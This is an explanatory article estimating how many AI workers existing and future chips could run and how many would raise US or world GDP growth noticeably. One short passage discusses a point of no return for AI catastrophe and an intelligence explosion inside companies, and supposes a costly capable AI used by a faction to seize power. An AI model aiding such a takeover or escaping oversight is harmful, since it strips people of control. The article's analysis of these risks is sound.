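# How many AI workers it would take to change the economy visibly, and whether growth or catastrophe would come first

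## What counts as an AI worker, and what counts as a visible effect?

AI labour is the work that AI systems do in place of people. It interests economists because output depends heavily on the number of workers, and a company can copy software far faster than a country can raise and train a person. The subject combines growth economics, which tries to explain why countries get richer over decades, with AI forecasting, which estimates what AI systems will be able to do, when, and at what cost.

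*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) puts the US labour force at about 165 million. If a single AI system joined it and did one office worker's job, statisticians couldn't detect the effect, but the effect of ten billion such systems would be visible. *Consequences of automating remote work*, an analysis by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, estimates that tens of billions of AI systems could double US output even on pessimistic assumptions, if they could do everything a person does at a computer. The threshold for a visible effect must lie somewhere between one and ten billion systems, and experts disagree widely about where. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that they disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to an economy, and less about how fast AI will progress.

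### Output and its usual growth

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value, adjusted for changes in prices, of the final goods and services that a country produces in a year. Final goods exclude inputs, such as the flour a baker buys to make bread. World output is the sum of every country's GDP. Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, points out that it also equals the number of people multiplied by their average income, since whatever a buyer spends becomes somebody's income. AI workers add to output without adding to the population, so their whole contribution raises output per person.

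A growth rate is the percentage by which output rises in a year. Output that grows at rate g doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, so a small difference in the rate can greatly change the doubling time.

| Growth a year | Doubling time | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | about 2,300 years | World output around 5000 BCE |
| 0.3% | about 230 years | World output around 1400 |
| 2% | 35 years | US output per person since about 1870 |
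| 3% | 23 years | World output since 1900 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | Explosive growth |

US growth has held steady at roughly 2% a year for 150 years, which compounds to nearly a twentyfold rise (Jones, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, 2026). Electrification, the combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet all arrived in that time, yet apparently none of them changed the long-run rate, as Jones observes in a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). Perhaps each invention only kept growth from slowing. If AI did speed up growth, it would be the first technology to do so in the leading economy since 1870.

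World output grows a little faster than output per person in the richest countries, because population growth and poorer countries catching up both add to it. Its growth has also sped up over the long run. In Davidson (2021), *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, growth first passes 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The early numbers are very uncertain, but few historians would dispute that growth was once far slower than it is now. Growth therefore sped up a hundredfold across 10,000 years of poor data, but not during the 150 years for which we have good data.

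### How large a change would show

A visible effect is a rise in growth large and lasting enough to distinguish from ordinary yearly variation. *Reliability of the NIPA Estimates of U.S. Economic Activity* (Fixler and Grimm, 2005) found that US quarterly growth from 1983 to 2002 averaged 3.4%, ranged from −3.0% to 9.3%, and had a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 2.4 percentage points.

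GDP figures also contain measurement error. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles US GDP, revises its figures for years as better data come in. According to BEA (2023), the first estimate of a quarter's growth differs from the latest one by 1.2 percentage points on average, and the early estimates correctly place growth above, near or below trend about 78% of the time. Annual figures are revised less, by an average of 0.3 to 0.4 points before adjustment for prices, according to BEA slides covering 1983 to 2009.

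A rough calculation shows how large an effect would have to be to be visible. If each quarter were independent of the last, a five-year average of growth would still vary by about half a point (2.4 divided by the square root of 20). Recessions and recoveries run over several quarters, so the real figure is somewhat higher. An extra tenth of a point a year from AI would therefore be too small to detect. An extra full point would probably take five years or more to stand out, while an extra five points would be plain within a year or two, unless they followed a recession. Even a visible rise may have a cause other than AI.

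### Why AI labour differs from other machinery

Firms have added machines to the economy for centuries without causing runaway growth, and the usual explanation is that people have to operate them. Davidson imagines building a billion excellent laptops and giving them to the workers who would gain most. Output rises, but a second billion helps less, and after ten billion, another billion makes almost no difference because nobody is left to use them.

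A standard equation captures the point. Erdil and Besiroglu write output as

Y = A · L^α · K^(1−α)

where L is labour, K is capital (machines, buildings and equipment), A is the level of technology, and α is 0.7. If a country doubles its capital and keeps the same workers, output rises by a factor of 2^0.3, or about 23%. If it doubles its workers as well, output doubles.

Economists call an input accumulable when a society can increase its stock by reinvesting what it produces. Capital is accumulable, and for most of history labour was too, because more output meant more food, and more food meant more people, who produced more and had more ideas. In Davidson's account, this feedback loop ended around 1880, when families in the richer countries began to have fewer children as their incomes rose. Growth stopped accelerating soon afterwards. The account fits the record, but many economists instead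 attribute the modern speed-up to a one-off change in production methods around the industrial revolution, and their models give less reason to expect another speed-up from AI.

If an AI system can do a worker's job, an economy can again accumulate labour by investing in it. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, the number of AI workers an economy gains each year is the money it invests in them divided by the cost of one, minus those that wear out. They put that cost at roughly $15,000, by taking an estimate of the computation a human brain performs, 10^15 operations a second, and pricing a year of it on AI hardware. At that price, a trillion dollars would buy about 67 million AI workers, equal to two-fifths of the US labour force. The $15,000 estimate is speculative because it assumes software as efficient as the brain, which nobody can yet check.

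The growth rate of AI chips is much less speculative. The common measure is the H100-equivalent, the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Conversable Economist's *Is GDP failing to capture AI* (2026) summarises a policy brief in which the economists Anton Korinek and Patrick McKelvey estimate that US AI computing capacity in this unit grew by more than 200% a year. This means it more than tripled annually, which no human workforce does. The newsletter Import AI quotes a passage in which they add that earlier fast-improving technologies complemented human labour in the aggregate, whereas AI may become a substitute for it.

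Growth depends heavily on whether AI complements workers or substitutes for them. In simulations by the research institute RAND, annual GDP growth was on average 3.8 percentage points higher when AI fully replaced workers than when it remained an assistant under human direction. That figure is an upper bound because RAND assumed that developers can make such systems safe and deploy them successfully. It also takes time to build chip factories and the electricity supply that chips need.

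### The AI worker as a unit

A count of AI workers has to specify what they do, because automation seldom takes over a whole job at once. A task is a specific piece of work within a job, and it is remote if a person can do it entirely through a computer and an internet connection. Epoch AI had a language model, GPT-4o, label every task in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, and it classed 34% of them as remote. But the five most important tasks were all remote in only 13% of occupations. An AI system that could do all remote work would therefore take over part of many jobs but relatively few whole jobs.

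The pay for remote jobs matters as well as their number. An input's income share is the fraction of GDP paid for it, and in standard models it determines how much a small increase in that input raises output. If labour's share is 0.7, then 1% more labour raises output by about 0.7%. Remote workers earn more than average. An earlier study by Dingel and Neiman, which Epoch AI cites, found that 37% of US jobs could be done from home and that those jobs accounted for 46% of wages.

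An AI worker is the amount of running AI that does as much work in a day as one person does in eight hours, on tasks the AI can do. It is a unit, like horsepower, and need not correspond to a separate program or machine.

There are at least two ways to measure an AI worker's day of work in tokens, the units in which language models read and write, each about three quarters of an English word. The first is based on the speed of human thought. To estimate how many such workers AI companies could run, Epoch AI assumes that people think at about 380 words a minute, which comes to some 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. The second is based on finished work. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, or 800,000 to 8 million for a full day. The second measure requires between 3 and 33 times as many tokens per worker, which reduces any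 estimate of the number of workers by the same factor. It fits the definition better, though it rests on one kind of task.

A single AI system can count as many AI workers. If it runs at 100 times human speed, and for 24 hours a day where a person works eight, it counts as 300 workers. If an hour of its work would be worth ten hours of an average worker's even at human speed, it counts as 3,000. The number of AI workers is therefore copies × speed × (hours per day ÷ 8) × quality. In slides for a February 2026 talk, Jones describes a scenario with billions of virtual research assistants that run 100 times faster than people. One billion of them working around the clock would count as 300 billion AI workers, before adjusting for quality.

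Quality is the hardest factor to convert into a number of workers. A superintelligent system is one that is better than the best human experts at practically all cognitive tasks, whether or not it is also faster or cheaper. We can estimate how many average people it would take to match its output on ordinary work, but not on a problem they cannot solve at all. A thousand average chemists cannot replace the one who sees how a synthesis works. Epoch AI notes that people also do many tasks that current AI systems cannot do, however much computing power they use, and on those tasks any quantity of AI counts as zero workers.

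Speed does not convert exactly into a head count either. When each step of a job depends on the last, a system a hundred times faster than a person can finish a hundred days of that person's work in a day, but a hundred people cannot. Dividing work among people is also inefficient. *Thoughts by a non economist on AI and economics* observes that humans sleep, take breaks and split work between them, so somebody has to isolate the context that each piece needs. A head count is most trustworthy for large volumes of ordinary work, which makes up most of GDP.

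### How well one kind of work replaces another

Even an unlimited supply of AI workers would leave some work to people. The effect on the economy would depend on how easily plentiful remote work could replace the other work, which would still be scarce. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If remote work becomes 1% cheaper relative to other work, firms use about σ% more of it relative to other work.

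Food and other goods substitute poorly for each other. Someone who is starving gets little from a second refrigerator, and someone with plenty of food soon stops spending more on groceries, however cheap they become. Epoch AI reports that studies often set σ between food and everything else at around 0.5. When σ is below 1, the input that becomes abundant earns a smaller share of income and the scarcer one limits output, which is why farming, once most of the economy, is now 1–2% of US GDP. When σ is above 1, the input that becomes cheaper earns a growing share. One of the main disputes in the field is whether remote work resembles food in this respect.

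A weak link is a task that production requires, so it limits output if nobody has automated it. Jones's example is the space shuttle Challenger, which was destroyed in 1986 because a rubber seal failed, even though its far more sophisticated parts worked.

### Four thresholds

The number of AI workers needed to change the world depends on the kind of change. The mildest is a visible effect, and by the arithmetic above, an extra percentage point of growth sustained for some years would probably be enough to count as one.

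Explosive growth means world output growing by at least 30% a year, about ten times its recent rate. Davidson describes this as a century's worth of economic and technological progress within ten years. Erdil and Besiroglu also require output to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year, so that recovery from a disaster does not count.

Mass job loss occurs when AI takes over work faster than the people it displaces can find other work, and employment or wages fall across a large part of the workforce. It can come before growth. If an AI worker replaces an employee and produces exactly what she did, and she finds no other work, employment falls while GDP stays the same.

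The last threshold is the point of no return, the time after which people can no longer do much to prevent an AI catastrophe. The term comes from Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, though he expects people's influence to dwindle over an extended period more than to end on a particular day. *Against GDP* argues against using economic growth to measure takeoff, the period in which AI goes from having modest effects to transforming the world. By a definition Kokotajlo attributes to the researcher Paul Christiano, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over four years (about 19% a year) before it first doubles in one year. Others expect an intelligence explosion, a self-sustaining acceleration in which AI systems improve AI systems. This could be well under way inside a few companies before it had much effect on the wider economy. Kokotajlo's own example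 is a single very capable AI that costs a million dollars a day to run. It would be far too expensive to replace office workers, but quite possibly worth the price to a political faction that wants to take power.

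## How many AI workers can existing computers run?

AI workers run on chips, so the world's stock of chips limits how many there can be. That limit is the number of tokens the chips can produce in a day divided by the number of tokens a day's work takes. Denain, Ho and Sevilla made this calculation for OpenAI and GPT-5, its leading model at the time, in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Epoch AI, October 2025). Their central estimate was 7 million AI workers.

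### From chips to tokens

OpenAI doesn't publish how many tokens its models generate, so the authors estimated the number in two ways, from the company's chips and from its customers' usage.

Working from press reports, they inferred that OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents and used 44% of them, or 480,000, for inference, which means running finished models rather than training new ones. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives an H100's rated speed as 1,979 trillion arithmetic operations a second at 8-bit precision, so 480,000 of them could in theory perform about 8 × 10^25 operations a day. They assumed that OpenAI gets only 5% to 30% of the rated speed, because chips are often idle until data arrives. That left roughly 10^25 operations a day.

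A language model performs about two operations (a multiplication and an addition) per active parameter for each token. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and the active ones are those the model uses on a given token. OpenAI keeps GPT-5's size secret, but one guess is that it has 50 to 300 billion active parameters, which would mean 100 to 600 billion operations per token. At that rate, 10^25 operations a day would produce 17 to 100 trillion tokens.

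The usage figures pointed to the low end of that range. ChatGPT handled 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, nearly six times as many as a year earlier, which suggested about 4 billion by September. If a message averages 4,000 tokens, and other companies' software built on OpenAI's models adds another quarter, the total is 20 trillion tokens a day. Combining the two approaches gave a median estimate of 19 trillion. The paper found some support for this in the roughly 35 trillion tokens a day that Google's models processed that July, although that total probably includes text that the models only read.

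### From tokens to workers

An output of 19 trillion tokens a day would support about 80 million AI workers if a day's work takes 240,000 tokens, the estimate based on thinking speed. It would support only 2.4 to 24 million if a day's work takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens, the estimate based on finished software tasks. Those tasks come from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete.

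Epoch AI blended the two conversions because the right one depends on the task. GPT-5 uses far fewer tokens to translate a document than a human translator's thoughts would fill, but far more to debug a program than a programmer's thoughts would. The blended estimate has a median of 7 million AI workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

The top of that interval is 750 times the bottom because it comes from multiplying several rough estimates. The share of rated speed that OpenAI achieves could vary sixfold, and so could the number of operations per token. The number of tokens in a day's work contributes the most uncertainty, since it could vary 33-fold. Better data on chips and model sizes would narrow the first two ranges. The third is harder to narrow because it depends on which tasks one counts.

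Seven million workers on 480,000 H100-equivalents is about 15 AI workers per chip, a rate that can be used to convert other chip counts. In *Compute as People*, the blogger caseymilkweed used prices to reach a rate of the same order of magnitude. On METR's tasks, about $80 spent on AI models replaced roughly 13 hours of human labour, or $6 an hour, which would rent an H100 for half an hour. One chip therefore does two hours of expert work per hour, or 48 hours of work a day, which equals six AI workers at eight hours each. The post's headline figure of 8 million workers from 4 million chips doesn't account for chips working three times as many hours as people; in eight-hour days, it comes to 24 million. Six and 15 workers per chip are close for estimates this rough, but both rely on METR's tasks, so they could share an error.

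### Counting brains instead

An older method compares chips with human brains instead of counting tokens. It divides the computation the available chips can perform by an estimate of what a human brain performs, usually the 10^15 operations a second that Erdil and Besiroglu used to price an AI worker. At that rate, a brain performs 8.6 × 10^19 operations a day, so OpenAI's 10^25 operations a day would match about 116,000 brains, which Epoch AI rounds to 100,000.

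That is about 70 times fewer than 7 million. Denain and colleagues put the gap at around 500 times, which doesn't match their own figures. The article's subtitle refers to "tens of millions" of workers, so the 500 may be left over from an earlier version of the estimate.

Part of the gap comes from the length of the working day. An AI worker only has to match eight hours of a person's time, which takes a third of the computation a brain does in a full day, so the brain-based count rises to about 350,000. The remaining factor of 20 implies that GPT-5 does a day's work with a twentieth of the operations a brain performs in those eight hours.

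The estimate of 10^15 for the brain may be too high, since neuroscientists can't measure the brain's computation directly. A brain also does much besides the job, such as seeing, balancing and learning from the day's events. But the comparison also favors GPT-5, because the token method counts only tasks that GPT-5 can already do, and those may be the ones that need the least computation. If the rest of a person's job takes much more, the number of AI workers able to replace people outright would be closer to the brain-based count. The brain method is a poor guide to what today's models can produce, but a useful warning about how much computation it could take to replace a person fully.

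### The count in 2026

In September 2026, Chan, Winter and colleagues also used the token method in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They divided OpenAI's output, which they rounded to 10^13 tokens a day, by 500,000 tokens per researcher-day, and got 20 million workers. Allowing for an error of about a factor of ten either way, they gave a range of 2 million to 200 million.

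This estimate is less of an update than its date suggests, because its ten trillion tokens a day is no higher than the 2025 figure, although OpenAI has added many chips since. The 500,000 tokens are the average that models wrote in runs of up to eight hours on RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems. Models may need a different number to equal an expert's eight hours. In a passage that caseymilkweed quotes, the benchmark's developers add that the models also read about 29 million tokens per run, or 58 for every token they wrote. Reading a token takes a chip much less time than writing one, but at that ratio reading still takes up a good part of the chip's time.

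The chip figures have improved more. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for five leading developers at the end of 2025. OpenAI split its computing power about evenly between running models and developing them. The last column of the table assumes that the other four did too, and that each H100-equivalent supports 15 AI workers.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% interval | AI workers if half the chips run models |
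|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 13 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 12 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 9 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 7 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 5 million |

Together these developers could have run about 46 million AI workers, but they used less than half of the world's AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Perhaps 16 million of these were running if data centres take three months to install them, or 12 million if they take six. Many of the chips outside the leading laboratories run the systems that select posts and advertisements on social media. Others run smaller companies' language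 models, or models for images, biology and robotics.

If half of the 16 million chips ran language models as efficiently as Epoch AI assumes OpenAI runs them, they could have supported about 120 million AI workers at the end of 2025, limited to tasks that GPT-5 can do. Using caseymilkweed's rate instead gives 48 million, and using the brain method gives about 6 million.

All of these estimates count what the chips could do. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much AI labour customers actually buy. One of its three calculations estimates how many workers the main AI providers' revenue, about $90 billion a year, would pay for. Its overall result was 6.8 million workers worldwide in early 2026. This figure comes from a personal blog and depends on many assumptions, including 2.9 million tokens for a day's work, so it deserves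 little weight on its own.

### How many tokens the world's chips could write

One can also calculate the world's token output from its hardware instead of from any company's usage. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) does this for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. It assumes that all 3.4 million of them run Kimi K2.6, an open model about as capable as GPT-5, and that every user gets at least 35 tokens a second.

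The number of AI workers that existing computers can run depends on how much text the model has to read before it writes. A model processes its whole input at once, which keeps a chip's arithmetic units busy, but then writes one token at a time. For each token, the chip has to fetch the model's parameters and a stored record of all the text so far from memory. Operators serve many users at once so that they can share each fetch of the parameters, but each user's record is separate and grows with the length of the text. Epoch AI calculates that a rack of 72 chips gains from serving more users at once up to about 870 users when inputs are 8,000 tokens long, but only up to about 130 when they are 25,000 tokens long.

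Real chips run slower than such calculations predict, so Epoch AI adjusted its model to fit 111 measured runs. In the best fit, chips reached about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory speed. The adjusted model gave outputs from 500 million to 20 billion tokens a second. The table converts these rates into AI workers, using the thinking-speed figure of 240,000 tokens a day and both ends of the range from METR's tasks.

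| Tokens read per 1,000 written | Tokens written a day | Workers at 240,000 tokens a day | Workers at 800,000 | Workers at 8 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 1,700 trillion | 7.2 billion | 2.2 billion | 220 million |
| 25,000 | 520 trillion | 2.2 billion | 650 million | 65 million |
| 128,000 | 43 trillion | 180 million | 54 million | 5 million |

The figures in the billions are misleading for office work because they apply to short questions with short answers, while an employee's job mostly consists of long tasks with a lot of background. A typical request from a coding agent (a model that does programming jobs by itself) contains around 25,000 tokens of input, and long sessions reach several hundred thousand. With inputs of 25,000 tokens or more and METR's measure of a day's work, the Blackwell chips could run between 5 million and 650 million AI workers. That range includes the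 estimate of 120 million, but it would also include an estimate of 12 million.

### How fast the number could grow

Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold, during the rush after ChatGPT's release. Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth is still slowing, but the evidence isn't statistically significant, and the slowdown could be a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. If sales keep growing at this pace, the total stock of computing power will grow at about the same rate.

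The number of workers per chip can also rise. Epoch AI's measure of the world's capacity to run agents rose 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing power rose 2.6-fold, so each unit of raw power did nearly twice as much. Better software adds to this gain. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price of a token at a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. In their notes, Chan and colleagues cite declines of 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the task. These figures measure the cost of matching an old model on a fixed test, and part of the decline comes from cheaper hardware. AI companies also spend much of what they save on larger models that think for longer. The projections below therefore cover three cases, in which efficiency stays flat, doubles or quadruples each year.

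The starting points are an estimated 120 million AI workers worldwide at the end of 2025, and 12 million in case that estimate is ten times too high.

| Workers at end of 2025 | Yearly growth in chips | Yearly growth in efficiency | Years to 100 million | Years to 1 billion | Years to 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 million | 2.5× | none | already reached | 2.3 | 4.8 |
| 120 million | 2.5× | 2× | already reached | 1.3 | 2.7 |
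| 120 million | 2.5× | 4× | already reached | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| 12 million | 2.5× | none | 2.3 | 4.8 | 7.3 |
| 12 million | 2.5× | 2× | 1.3 | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| 12 million | 2.5× | 4× | 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.9 |

When growth is this fast, even a large error in the starting count shifts the dates by only a few years. A starting count that is ten times too high delays every threshold by two and a half years if only chips improve, and by one year if efficiency also quadruples annually. On these assumptions, the world's computers could run a billion AI workers sometime between late 2026 and late 2030. With both improvements, the number of workers grows tenfold a year, the same pace caseymilkweed assumed when projecting enough computing power for all of the world's roughly one billion knowledge workers by 2027.

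Companies may run out of money before the later dates. Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output, and estimates that chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year. To keep buying 2.5 times as much computing power each year as the year before, companies would have to nearly double their spending annually, to about $14 trillion by 2030, which is more than a tenth of current world output. The largest buyers have been raising their spending by about 70% a year, which is too slow to keep up that pace. Growth in chips alone could plausibly provide enough computing power for a billion AI workers, but ten billion would need large gains in efficiency, or an economy that AI had already made much bigger.

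One company's computing power can grow faster than the world's for a while if the company takes a larger share of the chips. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. At that rate, the number of AI workers it could run would grow from 7 million in October 2025 to 100 million in just under two years, even with no gain in efficiency.

### The AI 2027 projection

In April 2025, a group of forecasters published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent within three years. Its supplement on computing power, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), projected that by the end of 2027 the leading company would run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed. These copies would do AI research and use only 6% of the company's chips. Working around the clock, they would count as about 150 million AI workers before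 any adjustment for quality.

The supplement's detailed table has a lower figure of 600,000 copies, each producing 430 tokens a second. That makes about 22 trillion tokens a day, only slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for all of OpenAI's models in 2025. Nearly all of the projected change therefore came from getting more work out of each token.

Dean also calculated how much total output falls when each copy runs faster. A thousand of the specialised chips expected for 2027 could run 440,000 copies of a very large model at 45 tokens a second each. A company that needed faster answers could instead run 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second each, but total output would fall by a factor of 15.

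The chip forecast has been close so far. Dean expected a world stock of 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI later estimated that about 20 million had been sold. The forecast of a million superintelligent copies is less certain. It depends on models improving as fast as they do in the scenario, and on assumptions about how the company would divide up its chips, which Dean described as a best guess, not an informed forecast.

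### What the count takes for granted

An AI worker is defined only for tasks that AI systems can do, so a count of 120 million doesn't mean that AI could fill 120 million jobs. Nobody has measured how many tokens a model would need for a day of negotiating, managing a project or auditing accounts.

Better models will be able to do more kinds of work, but they may also cost more to run. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, cost 7.5 times as much per token as Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI guesses that half of OpenAI's price is profit and that Kimi sells at close to cost. If so, GPT-5.5 takes nearly four times as much computing power per token, and the same chips would run only about a quarter as many workers, unless the stronger model finished its tasks in fewer tokens. Chan and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that expert-level systems will cost no more to run than today's.

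The number of tokens used per task could also rise. According to reports that Epoch AI cites, Apple lets some of its software engineers spend up to $300 a day on AI, enough to buy 5 million written tokens from Claude Opus 4.7, a leading model at the time, or 25 million from Kimi K2.6. Meta's average is about 1 million a day per employee. These people use AI alongside their own work, so the figures don't measure what it would take to replace them. But if a full replacement did need 25 million tokens a day, the 19 trillion a day that OpenAI's models wrote in 2025 would support only 760,000 workers.

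Existing users also want the chips. Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, while the supply that the world's chips can produce at a fixed model size is growing 3.4-fold. A shortage would push up the price of running large models, and a company that wanted to run a million AI office workers would have to outbid the companies whose search engines, chatbots and coding assistants already fill the data centres.

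## How many would it take to move GDP noticeably?

About 2.4 million AI workers able to do any job would add one percentage point to US growth for a year, and about 50 million would do the same for world growth. Both figures come from a rule based only on how much of an input the economy already uses and what fraction of GDP is spent on it.

### The first-order rule

A firm that wants to maximise profit keeps hiring until one more worker would bring in only about as much as she costs. An extra worker therefore adds roughly her own pay to output. If a country has L workers who each earn w, and N more join them, output Y rises by about N × w. As a fraction of total output, that is

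ΔY / Y ≈ (N / L) × (wL / Y) = (N / L) × s

where s is labour's income share. In words, output rises by the percentage increase in the input times the input's income share. Turned round, the number of workers that raises output by a fraction r is N = r × L / s.

Hulten's theorem is a version of the rule for improvements in a technology. *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025) gives an example in which a technology accounts for a fifth of all spending, so a 10% fall in its productivity lowers total output by about 2%. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) derives the same result for AI in the phase where it substitutes for workers: a 1% improvement in automation raises GDP by 1% times the AI sector's sales as a fraction of GDP. If those sales were 1% of GDP, making AI 10% more productive would raise GDP by only 0.1%.

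That version is awkward for head counts because the rule only works for small percentage changes, and AI labour starts near zero and can multiply many times over. It is easier to treat AI workers as additions to the existing labour force, because a few million are still a small percentage of it.

The rule also assumes that pay matches what a worker contributes. Where employers have the bargaining power to pay less, the rule underestimates each extra worker's contribution and so overstates how many it would take to move GDP noticeably.

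### Why the elasticity of substitution hardly matters yet

The rule takes no account of how well remote work can replace other work. For small changes it doesn't have to. Epoch AI models output as

Y = A[αR^ρ + (1 − α)M^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where R is remote work, M is all other work, α is the remote share (34%) and ρ = 1 − 1/σ. If remote work grows by a fraction x from its present level, output grows by approximately

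αx − α(1 − α)x² / (2σ)

The first term is the first-order rule. The elasticity σ appears only in the second term, which contains x squared. When x is 3%, the first term is 1.02 percentage points. The second term subtracts 0.02 percentage points if σ is 0.5, Epoch AI's pessimistic value, and almost nothing if σ is 10, its optimistic value.

The table gives the exact results of Epoch AI's function for larger increases.

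| Increase in remote work | First-order rule | Output gain if σ = 0.5 | Output gain if σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 3.4% | 3.2% | 3.4% |
| Doubling | 34% | 20% | 33% |
| Tenfold | 306% | 44% | 285% |

Two economists who disagree completely about σ should therefore agree about how much the first few million AI workers would affect GDP. Their forecasts start to diverge when there are about as many AI workers as people doing remote work now, and are very different after a tenfold increase.

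### Head counts for one point of growth

If AI workers can do any job, raising US output by 1% would take about 2.4 million of them. This assumes a labour force of 165 million and Erdil and Besiroglu's labour share of 0.7 (0.01 × 165 million / 0.7). By some measures, labour's share is closer to 0.6, which would raise the number to 2.8 million.

Slightly fewer AI workers would be needed if they could do only remote jobs, because those jobs pay more. The jobs that Dingel and Neiman classify as possible to do from home make up 37% of US jobs, or about 61 million, and earn 46% of wages, or 32% of GDP. A remote worker therefore earns about a quarter more than the average worker, and adding one raises output by correspondingly more. At this scale, the total amount of remote work doesn't separately affect the number of AI workers needed, but it does determine how soon the rule stops holding.

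The world's labour force is roughly 3.6 billion people. The last row of the table is based on caseymilkweed's figure of one billion knowledge workers and a guess that they earn 46% of wages, the same share as Americans in remote jobs.

| What the AI workers can do | People doing it now | Share of GDP | AI workers for one point of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any job, US | 165 million | 70% | 2.4 million |
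| Remote jobs, US | 61 million | 32% | 1.9 million |
| Any job, world | 3.6 billion | 70% | 51 million |
| Knowledge work, world | 1 billion | 32% | 31 million |

With a labour share of 0.6, the third row becomes 60 million. So one point takes roughly 2 to 3 million AI workers in the US and 30 to 60 million worldwide.

The world figures depend a lot on where the AI workers work. They are calculated on the assumption that AI labour spreads across countries as human labour does, and that an AI worker in a poor country produces as little as a person there because it faces the same shortage of equipment, roads and reliable electricity. The US produces about a quarter of world output with under 5% of the world's workers. If all the AI workers joined the US economy instead, about 9 million could add a percentage point to world growth by adding about four percentage points to US growth.

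Computing power would not be the obstacle in the US. At 6 to 15 AI workers per chip, as estimated earlier, 2.4 million would need 160,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents, at most 2% of the total chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025. AI workers can't do every job, but if they could, the 7 million that Epoch AI thinks OpenAI could run would add about three points to US output.

All these figures also assume that the people whom AI workers displace find other work; otherwise output rises by less.

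### A new batch every year

Adding 2.4 million AI workers permanently raises the level of output by 1%, but growth returns to normal the following year. Erdil and Besiroglu distinguish this level effect, a one-time increase in output, from a growth effect, a lasting increase in output's growth rate. To get a growth effect from labour alone, an economy has to add a new batch of AI workers every year.

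Each year's batch also has to be slightly bigger than the last, because it must equal 1.4% of a workforce that already includes the earlier batches. Adding one percentage point to growth every year for ten years would take about 25 million AI workers in total. Adding three points would take about 87 million, more than half the size of the present US labour force.

In June 2024, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) projected that the potential US labour force would grow by 0.8% a year until 2029, or about 1.3 million people a year, and by 0.4% a year from 2030 to 2034, or about 0.7 million. For AI labour to add a percentage point to annual GDP growth, the combined workforce of people and AI would have to grow about three times as fast as CBO projected for the years until 2029.

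### Systems worth ten or a hundred workers

The US would need 2.4 million AI workers for one point. That means 240,000 AI systems if each is worth ten average workers, or 24,000 if each is worth a hundred. The world would need about 5 million systems in the first case and 500,000 in the second. These figures hold only if customers want that much more of the work these systems do and there is enough equipment for them to do it with.

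Suppose all 24,000 systems do one job that now employs 1% of the labour force at average pay. They would multiply the amount of work done in that occupation by about 2.4. If other work is a poor substitute for it (σ = 0.5, about as poor as other goods are for food), output rises by about 0.4% instead of 1%. Even an infinite number of these systems would add only 0.7%, because the economy can use only so much work of that kind. The same systems spread over a hundred occupations would add close to 1%. The range of occupations therefore matters even when there are few AI workers, and a system that can do the work of a hundred chemists adds little to GDP if the economy has work for only ten more.

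Customers would probably pay much less for AI work than for human work. Epoch AI estimates that a programming task that takes an engineer an hour costs $50 to $100 in wages but $1 to $10 with GPT-5. Firms would buy more programming at that price. Real GDP adjusts for price changes, so the extra work would still count at close to its old value, as long as statisticians recognise the lower bill as a fall in price.

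The effect also depends on how much equipment is available. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) gives an illustration in which automating all work only doubles output in an economy with equal amounts of capital and labour, but raises it elevenfold in one with much more capital. The difference is smaller when only a few AI workers are added. If the stock of other capital stays fixed, it takes the 2.4 million AI workers in the table to raise GDP by 1%. If firms expand their laboratories, factories and vehicles in step with the larger workforce, output grows in proportion to labour, and 1.65 million are enough.

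This condition also applies to a single system that does the work of a hundred people. If it designs as many experiments as a hundred chemists, somebody has to supply enough benches and reagents for a hundred chemists, or the experiments will be delayed.

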